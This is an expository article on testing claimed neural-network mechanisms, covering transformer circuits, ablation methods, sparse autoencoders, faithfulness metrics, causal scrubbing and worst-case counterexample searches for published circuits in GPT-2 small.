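# Searching for inputs that refute a claimed neural network mechanism

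## Circuits, features and how they are usually tested

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network by working out what its internal parts compute. It typically produces mechanism claims, which are statements that specific parts of a network, working in a specific way, produce a specific behaviour. According to one much-studied claim, 26 components of a small language model identify which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. Researchers usually test such a claim by measuring how well it matches the network's behaviour on average, using ordinary inputs from the same task on which they found the mechanism. A stricter test is to search for individual inputs on which the network behaves differently from what the claim predicts. Both tests require some knowledge of how the network works, a way to run one part of it in isolation, and a measure of the distance between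 two outputs.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard model to study is GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about 120 million parameters. It is tiny by current standards, which is largely why researchers have been able to analyze it in such detail.

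Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Each layer reads the current vector and adds its result to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself.

Attention heads and MLP layers do the writing. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another. At each position it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, forms a weighted average of what the residual stream holds there (after a linear transformation), and adds the result to the stream at its own position. An MLP layer, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on a single position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a few thousand numbers, its neurons, puts these through a nonlinear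 function, and maps them back into the stream with another matrix. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write layer $l$ at token $t$ as

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right), \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

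where $h$ runs over the heads of the layer. GPT-2 small stacks twelve such layers with twelve heads apiece, so it has 144 heads and twelve MLP layers.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives that token's probability. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3.56 higher than another's is about 35 times as likely.

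### Running a circuit alone

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that researchers believe is responsible for one behaviour. The network is usually represented as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. The circuit is a small part of this graph.

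A circuit can't run by itself, because its later components read a stream to which the whole network contributes. Researchers therefore run the entire network and overwrite the output of everything outside the circuit, a step they call ablation. The choice of replacement matters. For example, GPT-2 small completes "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany". To test a circuit on this sentence, researchers must choose what to substitute for the output of each attention head that the circuit leaves out.

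Zero ablation replaces that head's output with a vector of zeros, so later layers receive nothing from it. The method is simple and still in use. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, zeroed all but eight components at a position and found that those eight still produced the model's prediction, while eight random ones never did in 115 trials. The objection is that zero is not a neutral value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls the value arbitrary for the model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy in practice and point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset.

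Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Wang and colleagues average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so for the Tiffany sentence the replacement would be the head's average output at the same position in sentences of the form "Then, A and B went to the house. C gave a basketball to". The average keeps what those sentences share, such as the grammar of someone giving something to someone, but loses the particular names and the fact that one name occurs twice.

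Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a single other sentence, the patch input, such as "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The method's main advantage is that the network produces every substituted value on some text. Its drawback is that the ablated parts now carry specific information about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, and those names may reach the output if the circuit is missing something important.

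The same method works for single connections. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a circuit as a set of edges. To cut the edge from component X to component Y, it subtracts X's output on the original sentence from Y's input and adds X's output on the patch input. X can thus send its original output along edges inside the circuit and its patched output along all other edges.

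### Three circuits that recur

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task in the Tiffany sentence: two names appear, one of them appears again as the giver, and the right continuation is the other name. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the recipient above the giver in 99.3 percent of over 100,000 generated sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They claim that the model finds all the names, drops any that occur twice, and outputs what remains. Of the 26 attention heads in the circuit, some detect the repeated name, others (S-Inhibition Heads) steer attention away from it, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name. The circuit also includes heads that lower the right answer's logit and backup heads that take over when the main Name Movers are disabled. The claim covers only attention heads, and the experiments did not alter the MLP layers.

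The greater-than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is sensible. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) reports that in GPT-2 small, a handful of attention heads in layers 5 to 9 find the start year and pass it to the end of the prompt. At that position, MLP layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. Layers 9 and 10 boost only the years after the start year, and layer 11 seems to boost roughly the next fifty, which limits the length of war the model predicts.

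In the docstring task, a four-layer transformer with no MLP layers reads a Python function and predicts which argument its documentation will describe next. If the function's first line lists "order, match, fields, model, old, parent" and the documentation has so far described "fields" and "model", the answer is "old". The published circuit has eight attention heads. According to the account, some carry the name of the last described argument ("model") to the end of the text, and others mark the argument that follows that name in the function's first line. A final pair uses the match between the carried name and the mark to attend to "old" and copy it to the output.

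### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Heads are convenient units because there are few of them. Neurons are less convenient, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. One common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo this. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few units out of many thousands:

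$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, computes how active each unit is. The function $\phi$ sets most of the entries of $f$ to zero; in the simplest case it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, one column per unit. Each unit is a feature. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use a version in which the decoder matrix is the transpose of the encoder matrix and the decoder has no offset. They train it to minimise

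$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|f\|_1$$

so that the rebuilt vector stays close to the original while the penalty, whose weight is $\alpha$, keeps the number of active features low.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so $\text{MLP}(x)$ replaces the first $x$ in the training loss. It stands in for a step of the computation, whereas an SAE re-describes the network's activations at one point, and its weights show which earlier features feed which later ones. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small whose strongest direct inputs are the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects Polish and similar surnames.

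*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) casts some doubt on whether transcoders find much that the neurons lack. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many features match a single neuron almost exactly. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features account for more than half of all feature activity. The remaining features vary more from one training run to the next, but many represent interpretable concepts, including word pairs that no neuron isolates.

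Nobody can describe millions of features by hand, so language models write the descriptions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) run the SAE over ten million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. They then show a large model 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and ask for an explanation. Another prompt scores the explanation, for instance by giving it to a model and asking which of a set of new passages activate the feature. Cunningham and colleagues instead score a description by the correlation between the activations a model predicts from it and the real ones. Descriptions can score poorly on this measure. Among the first five features of one of their SAEs, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, and "actions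 performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from a feature's strongest activations tend to be specific but miss the rest of what activates it.

### The natural test

The natural way to test a claimed mechanism is to measure its average fit on held-out inputs from the ordinary task distribution. For IOI, the usual measure is the logit difference between the two names. Wang and colleagues ran the circuit with mean ablation and found that its average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives the often-repeated figure of 87 percent. Hanna and colleagues measured the total probability on valid years minus the total on invalid ones. Their circuit recovered 89.5 percent of the full model's value when the patch inputs had start years ending in 01.

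Later work rescales the score so that a network with everything ablated gets 0 and the full network gets 1. In the formula of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ to a network $N$ is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the fully ablated network. The number depends on the ablation as well as on the circuit: Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured the same IOI circuit at 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation.

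Logit difference compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole output. If the full network assigns probability $P(i)$ to token $i$ and the circuit assigns $Q(i)$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Suppose "Tiffany" and "Sean" were the only possible tokens, and the full network gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A circuit that gives 0.6 and 0.4 ranks the right token first but gives it too little probability. Its KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. A circuit that reverses the network's two probabilities has a divergence of about 1.76, and one that matches the network exactly has a divergence of 0. The divergence grows without bound as the circuit's probability for the network's preferred token approaches zero. The natural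 test with this measure is the average KL divergence over many inputs.

Researchers also usually test SAEs and transcoders with averages. They report the average reconstruction error over a large body of text, or replace the real layer's output with the SAE's or transcoder's and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Description scores are also averages over sampled passages. These measures can disagree. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer and corrected their output with one trained linear map. Measured by KL divergence, this reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately.

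### A wrong answer and a wrong explanation

An adversarial example, in the ordinary sense, is an input designed to make a network err. Wang and colleagues built some for GPT-2 small. According to their explanation, the model finds the repeated name and avoids it, so they wrote passages in which both names repeat. In one, John and Mary go to a store, an extra sentence in the middle reports that Mary enjoyed her day, and John then hands over a bottle of milk. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time on these passages, compared with 0.7 percent on ordinary IOI sentences. Adding a third mention of John instead had no such effect. These results mostly support the explanation, because the researchers used it to find the weakness. The support is only partial because the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

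An attack on the explanation looks for an input on which the circuit's output differs from the network's, even though the network may be right. On the Tiffany sentence, GPT-2 small ranks "Tiffany" far ahead of every other token. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran the IOI circuit on it, with the Samuel, Adam and Daniel sentence as patch input, the circuit's top token was "them". "Daniel", a name that occurs only in the patch input, came third. The sentence is ordinary and the model handles it correctly, but the circuit does not account for what the model does. Conversely, the explanation passes on an input where the network and the circuit make the same mistake.

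When an explanation consists of features, it is easy to confuse an error in the explanation with a real change in the network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a sentence whose most active features concern growing a pathogen. After a light rewording, the most active features concern workplace culture. Some of the change in the features may correctly reflect a change in the network, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's own next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases. Comparing the explanation before and after a rewording can't distinguish these possibilities, so the explanation has to be compared with the network on each input.

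Averages are a poor way to make that comparison, for two reasons. The first is that errors in opposite directions cancel, which affects any score that can be too high or too low. If the network's logit difference is 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other, the circuit recovers 100 percent of the average but matches the network on neither sentence. In practice, a circuit that an automated method extracted for IOI scored 1.486 under mean ablation in measurements by Zhang and colleagues, so on average it favours the right name considerably more than the model does.

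KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different inputs cannot cancel, but averaging can still hide large errors on a few inputs. Suppose a circuit has a divergence of 0.1 on 98 percent of inputs and 5 on the other 2 percent. The average is just under 0.2, lower than that of the mildly underconfident circuit in the two-name example, even though this circuit fails badly on the 2 percent. These failures are more troubling when the inputs have something in common, because the network then probably handles that class of inputs with parts that the circuit leaves out, whereas failures scattered at random might be dismissed as noise. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that IOI sentences about romantic gifts are such a class.

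A circuit may also fail to reproduce the model's own mistakes. GPT-2 small rarely fails at IOI, with 225 errors in 26,000 prompts in one test set of Zhang and colleagues. Under mean ablation, the published circuit, which has a faithfulness of 0.956, picked the same name as the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model gets right but on only 15.2 percent of those that it gets wrong. Because the model's errors are so rare, the circuit would still agree with the model on about 98.8 percent of all prompts at these rates.

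## Stating a mechanism so that one input can refute it

Whether a single bad input counts against a circuit depends on what the researchers claimed. The statement that 26 heads perform indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is so loose that almost no result could refute it. Before searching for a counterexample, researchers have to specify the claim's scope, the predicted quantity, a measure of divergence, a tolerance, and how many inputs must stay within that tolerance.

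The scope of a claim is the set of inputs it applies to. For IOI, the scope could be the sentences that a few templates generate, or every English sentence in which one of two named people gives the other something. A passage with an extra sentence in the middle tests the broader claim but not the narrower one. If researchers set the scope only after seeing a counterexample, they can always define it to exclude that counterexample.

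The predicted quantity may be the whole output distribution, the top token, the gap between two logits or, for a sparse autoencoder feature, whether the feature is active. This choice affects which inputs refute the claim. On the Tiffany sentence, the IOI circuit's top token was "them", which refutes a claim about the top token, but the circuit may still prefer the correct name to the other one.

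The measure turns the mismatch on an input $x$ into a number $d(x)$, such as a KL divergence, and the tolerance $t$ is the largest value that still counts as agreement. Under resample ablation, $d(x)$ also depends on the patch input, so anyone stating the claim has to specify whether the tolerance applies to every patch input or only to the average over them.

That leaves the quantifier. Write $S$ for the scope and $P$ for the distribution from which ordinary inputs come. A claim can then take three forms:

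$$\text{average:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[d(x)] \le t$$

$$\text{percentile:}\quad \Pr_{x\sim P}\,[d(x)\le t] \ge \frac{p}{100}$$

$$\text{universal:}\quad d(x)\le t \ \text{ for every } x \in S$$

One input with $d(x) > t$ refutes the universal claim but usually doesn't refute the average or percentile claim. An input that turns up once in 10,000 and has a divergence of 5 adds only 0.0005 to the average. The percentile claim sets no limit on the divergence of the worst $100-p$ percent of inputs. If $d$ is never negative, the average does limit how common large failures can be. For example, if the average is 0.2, at most 4 percent of inputs can have a divergence of 5 or more, but the average doesn't identify those inputs. Sampling can estimate an average or a percentile, whereas a universal claim over a scope too large to enumerate needs a proof.

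Suppose that ablating everything outside a circuit changes a model's loss, its penalty for wrong predictions, by +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5 on four inputs. The mean change is 0, as it would be for a perfect circuit. Ignoring signs, the mean change is 0.75 and the largest is 1. With a tolerance of 0.8 on the size of the change, the average claim holds. The percentile claim holds for $p = 50$ and fails for $p = 90$. The universal claim fails because the first two inputs are counterexamples.

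He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate the minimum number of interventions needed, on average, to establish a claim by experiment. This number depends on the information distance $D^*$, which is the average information each intervention gives for telling the actual network apart from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. Otherwise, certifying it with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ takes at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ interventions on average. In their circuit experiments, they replace the activations of a few components with those from another input and count how often the output changes as predicted. If the true success rate is 98 percent and the claim is that it exceeds 95 percent, $D^*$ is about 0.012, so an error probability of 5 percent requires roughly 250 interventions.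 A claim that it exceeds 97 percent requires about 1,500.

He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 such claims in seven language models, and for 89 percent of them the resources required fell within a range registered beforehand. This is strong evidence for claims of the average form. But a circuit that clears a threshold of 95 percent may still fail on one prompt in twenty, and the same theory implies that random sampling can never certify a claim that allows no exceptions. A network that fails on one prompt in a billion makes such a claim false but is nearly impossible to distinguish from one that never fails. $D^*$ is zero because failures can be arbitrarily rare.

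### The call for falsifiable claims

Calls for interpretability claims to be refutable predate most circuit research. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and that attractive pictures made the problem worse. Their main example was the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Other researchers had replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones and found that several popular methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps looked right to people because they highlighted edges, which people also notice.

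Leavitt and Morcos illustrate their remedy with four versions of one hypothesis, each stronger than the last. The first is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function", which nothing could refute because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The second predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but weak. The third predicts that ablating them lowers test accuracy. The fourth predicts that ablating neurons selective for, say, curves lowers accuracy on images with curves in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis that the network relies on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a combination should do more damage than removing single neurons.

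Even the fourth version is about accuracy over a set of images, so no single image could refute it. A claim is falsifiable in this sense as long as some experiment could contradict it. For one input to refute a claim, the claim must also be stated as holding for every input in its scope.

Two position papers from 2026 make the same argument about current methods. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think that causal and mechanistic work comes closer than heat maps did to the standard Leavitt and Morcos set, but list three ways it falls short. Intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours, the same intervention has different effects on similar inputs, and several features can each appear to cause the same behaviour. The second problem concerns exceptions, which an average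 effect would hide. *Position* (2026) asks authors who use causal language to list the assumptions their conclusion depends on, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. It objects to papers that report a faithfulness score instead of those assumptions.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) introduced a general procedure for deriving a numerical prediction from a hypothesis about a network. The procedure is based on the idea that any hypothesis about what a component computes implies that some of the component's activations are interchangeable.

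In one example, a network takes three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two results, while C also feeds into D but does not matter. If this is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) can replace its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number exceeds 3 in both, and C's activation can come from any input.

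The algorithm makes these swaps throughout the network at once, working back from the output. For example, the reference input could be (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes.

1. The algorithm draws a random input with the same hypothesised value at D, say (8, 0, 4), and rebuilds D's activation for that input.
2. For A it draws an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about whether the first number exceeds 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B it draws one that agrees about the second number, such as (2, 3, 5). For C it draws any input.
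3. A reads only the 4 from its input. Its other two numbers come from a random input, because the hypothesis gives them no role in A. The algorithm treats B in the same way.
4. D combines the three activations, which may never have occurred together, and the algorithm scores the result against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

Repeating this for many reference inputs gives an average, the scrubbed loss. A correct hypothesis should leave it about equal to the model's ordinary loss. Chan and colleagues report the comparison as a percentage:

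$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after randomly shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. A hypothesis that explains nothing scores about 0 percent, and a correct one scores 100 percent.

Causal scrubbing can catch errors in a claimed mechanism. Chan and colleagues used it to test the standard account of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In a two-layer model, the simple version of the account recovered only 35 percent of the loss, and adding further routes for the information raised this to 86 percent. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a test on a program that adds four digits in a known order. Among 24 hypotheses about the order, those further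 from the real one had a higher loss after scrubbing.

A hypothesis that treats a whole sorting routine as a single component will pass the test whichever sorting algorithm the network uses. Two algorithms that agree on every test input may also behave very differently on other inputs, so a pass supports the claim only within the domain the test inputs came from.

### Cancellation and the worst allowed swaps

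More seriously, a hypothesis can be wrong about the network's outputs and still recover all of the loss. The simplest example in *Practical Pitfalls* has two-bit inputs, all equally common. The right answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The model returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random.

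| Input | Right answer | Model's output | Model's loss | Average scrubbed loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average loss is 0.5 before and after the swaps, although the hypothesis is wrong about half of the model's outputs. The swaps lower the loss on some inputs as much as they raise it on others, which *Practical Pitfalls* calls cancellation.

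The model in this example is no better than chance, but cancellation can also occur in a model that has learned something. Suppose a program sums a list but its answer is always 2 too high. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it. Swapping that number changes the error from 2 to 0 in a quarter of cases and to 4 in another quarter, so the average error stays at 2, compared with 6 for random labels. Cancellation can occur only in a model that makes errors, because swaps cannot improve on a perfect score.

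A false hypothesis can even make a model look better than it is. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a guessing game with easy and hard rounds. The model guesses blindly in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, where wrong guesses carry a larger penalty. The false hypothesis is that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. The algorithm then replaces half of the "I don't know" answers with correct guesses from easy rounds. Under the appendix's scoring rules, this raises the average score from 0.25 points a round to about 2.6.

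*Practical Pitfalls* recommends looking at each input separately, which exposes all of these cases. A commenter suggested averaging the absolute change in loss, which would give 0.5 in the two-bit example instead of 0. Others preferred to compare the scrubbed output directly with the model's output, because two quite different answers can have the same loss. But outputs can also match when the explanation is incomplete. One causal scrubbing author gave the example of a network that computes $\sin x + \sin x - \sin x$. A circuit with only the first term matches its output perfectly but omits the other two.

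Another remedy is to choose the swaps adversarially instead of at random. The appendix had already proposed letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changes much, an idea it credits largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that studies formal explanations of neural networks. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls*, Buck Shlegeris, another causal scrubbing author, suggested a more direct version. If a hypothesis is true, no set of swaps it allows should affect the output, so a tester can pick the set that makes the hypothesis look worst.

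In the two-bit example, the tester would swap 00 with 10 and leave the other two inputs alone. The hypothesis allows this because both have 0 as their second bit. The model then gets all four inputs wrong, and its loss doubles from 0.5 to 1. Shlegeris thought the proposal was equivalent to the earlier one, in which the adversary adds details and the algorithm still draws swaps at random. Someone pointed out in reply that choosing the single worst swap can be a stricter test, as it is here. Under the earlier proposal, the adversary does best by adding that the first bit matters whenever the second is 1. This blocks the swaps that help the model, but random swaps between 00 and 10 raise the loss only to 0.75.

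A *Practical Pitfalls* author agreed with Shlegeris that judging a hypothesis by its worst experiment would expose the paper's examples, but expected the worst result to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. That worry is reasonable for someone trying to improve a hypothesis step by step, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether the hypothesis ever fails.

### Scores without a fixed threshold

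Causal scrubbing measures the percentage of the loss that a hypothesis recovers, but researchers still have to decide whether that percentage is high enough. Chan and colleagues applied it to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, with 99.99 percent accuracy. They hypothesized that two heads check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and begins with an opening one, while a third checks the nesting. This general hypothesis recovered 93 percent of the loss. A more detailed version, which also specified where the heads get their information, recovered 72 percent.

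The 72 percent corresponds to a loss of 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the original model. About 26 percent of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignores its input and always gives a 26 percent chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573 and score about 87 percent on the same scale. These scores are so high because the zero point is a loss of 4.30, measured by shuffling the model's answers. The model is extremely confident, so shuffling produces many confident mistakes, which raise the loss.

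The hypothesis still has some value, since the scrubbed model classified 82 percent of strings correctly, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced". The researchers attributed the high loss to the scrubbed model's overconfidence and expected a simple recalibration to remove much of it. But a reader who saw only the "72 percent" score probably wouldn't guess that a constant answer has a lower loss than the scrubbed model.

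Random swaps also inflated a hypothesis's score in the same project. Swapping the whole input to the nesting head at each position recovered 77 percent of the loss. A more specific hypothesis, which split that input into four parts and allowed each to be swapped separately, recovered 84 percent. It should not have scored higher, because it also allowed every swap that the first one did. The score rose because mixing parts from different strings diluted the signals that caused the head's errors. The researchers rejected the improvement and noted that an adversary could choose to swap the parts together, which brings the score back to 77 percent.

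A few months after publication, one of the causal scrubbing authors admitted they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret the scores. The author proposed judging explanations by how useful they are instead, for instance in helping people construct adversarial examples.

Another response is to set the threshold for passing before seeing the result. One of the criteria for circuits in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) is that a model that runs through the proposed circuit must behave like the original within "a small, predefined tolerance". The wording doesn't specify whether the tolerance applies to the average across inputs or to every input.

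McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fixed four thresholds before analyzing a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. The average KL divergence between the exact bracket algorithm and the model had to be below 0.0001. The largest mean squared difference between the described weights and the real ones had to be below 0.001. The correlation between predicted and measured effects had to be above 0.99 for each of two kinds of intervention. McCann argues that a claim that misses a threshold "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". The KL divergence was 1.74 times its limit, and McCann reported the miss.

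Passing the other three thresholds is weak evidence for the description. McCann built the description from the trained model's own weights, so the weights matched by construction. The first method of predicting intervention effects failed badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five training runs. Its replacement passed with correlations above 0.9995, but only because its predictions are mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effects. McCann acknowledges that these passes are only sanity checks. When McCann applied the description to other training runs, where the test could fail, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69.

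*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer, in this case a planted hint that names a wrong option. Eftekharizadeh fixed every estimator, control and decision rule in advance and analyzed each test set once. In the most promising case, a direction in the model's activations predicted the hint almost perfectly, and editing the activations along it had a large effect on the explanation. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so the result failed its control. Eftekharizadeh concludes from such failures only that the claim is "not established", because the model might use the hint in some other way. A counterexample to a universal claim is more decisive, because a claim about every input is false if even one input contradicts it.

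### Explanations meant as averages

Many researchers would reply that they never made a universal claim. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends comparing average losses on these grounds. It argues that part of what a network does on any input is noise, and an explanation that had to match every output would have to account for that noise too. Taken to the extreme, this standard would require explaining the outputs of an untrained network, which does nothing interesting. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls*, a defender of averages added that researchers often want to explain an average, such as a model's good performance on a validation set. Such an explanation could reasonably leave out random interference between features, or a rule of thumb that occasionally fires without affecting average performance.

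This is a fair objection to a universal claim with a very tight tolerance, and the simplest answer is to set the tolerance above the noise. The objection does less to justify using averages for prediction, which was the defender's purpose. The defender wanted to understand why a model does well on one set of inputs in order to judge whether it will do well on another. A critic in the same discussion replied that a mechanism with no net effect on the first set may be crucial on the second, or may ruin the model's performance there. In the two-bit model, for example, the false hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss over all four inputs. If only 00 and 10 occur, the model is always right and its loss is 0, but the scrubbed loss is still 0.5.

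## Sampling a task's own inputs for the circuit's worst cases

The easiest way to look for counterexamples is to draw many inputs from the ordinary task distribution and examine the ones on which the circuit does worst. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this in 2024 for the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits, in what appears to be the first direct worst-case test of published circuits. Their title calls the evaluation adversarial, but they only sampled inputs, whereas later work optimizes them with gradient-guided search.

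### A million pairs per circuit

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 clean inputs, which are the texts whose continuation the circuit should explain, and 1,000 patch inputs. They combined every clean input $x$ with every patch input $\tilde{x}$, which gave a million pairs, and computed the divergence for each:

$$d(x,\tilde{x}) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big)$$

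Here $M(x)$ is the full network's output distribution, and $C(x,\tilde{x})$ is the distribution when all connections outside the circuit carry activations from $\tilde{x}$. They then looked at the high percentiles and the maximum, and compared the network's top three tokens with the circuit's on the ten worst pairs.

The inputs came from datasets built for earlier work on automatic circuit discovery. These datasets fill the slots of a template from fixed lists. The IOI dataset's gift list has only eight items: ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack.

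In this design any patch input can go with any clean input, so a sentence about a basketball at a house may receive activations from a sentence about a drink in a garden. The original datasets were more restrictive, since IOI patch inputs kept the place and the object, docstring patch inputs changed only parameter names, and greater-than patch inputs kept the event and the century. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the freer pairing by arguing that the published IOI explanation never mentions places or objects, so if it is right, scrambling that information outside the circuit should do no harm. They also ran the test with a million pairs matched as in the original datasets.

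| Task | Patch inputs | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th | 99.9th | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | any | 5.15 | 5.12 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 3.66 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 2.07 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.65 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 1.11 | 3.29 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
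| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With any patch input, all three circuits already do badly on average. A circuit that swaps the network's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two names has a divergence of about 1.76. The IOI circuit's mean is almost three times that, which is large enough to notice without a worst-case test.

In the matched results, the IOI circuit's mean falls to 0.59 and half of the pairs are below 0.42, but the maximum is 15 times the mean. With a tolerance of 2, the circuit satisfies a claim about the average and one about 95 percent of pairs, but not one about all pairs. The tail is also much longer than that of a normal distribution. One matched IOI pair in 10,000 lies more than 8.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.7 for a normal distribution. The greater-than circuit does well, with no divergence above 0.60 in a million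 pairs.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent, and those given above come from its summary table. The table's maxima are 8.83 for IOI and 9.97 for docstring, but the paper's lists of the worst matched pairs start at 7.07 and 8.73. The text also puts the worst matched docstring pair 9.97 standard deviations above the mean, while the table gives 9.19.

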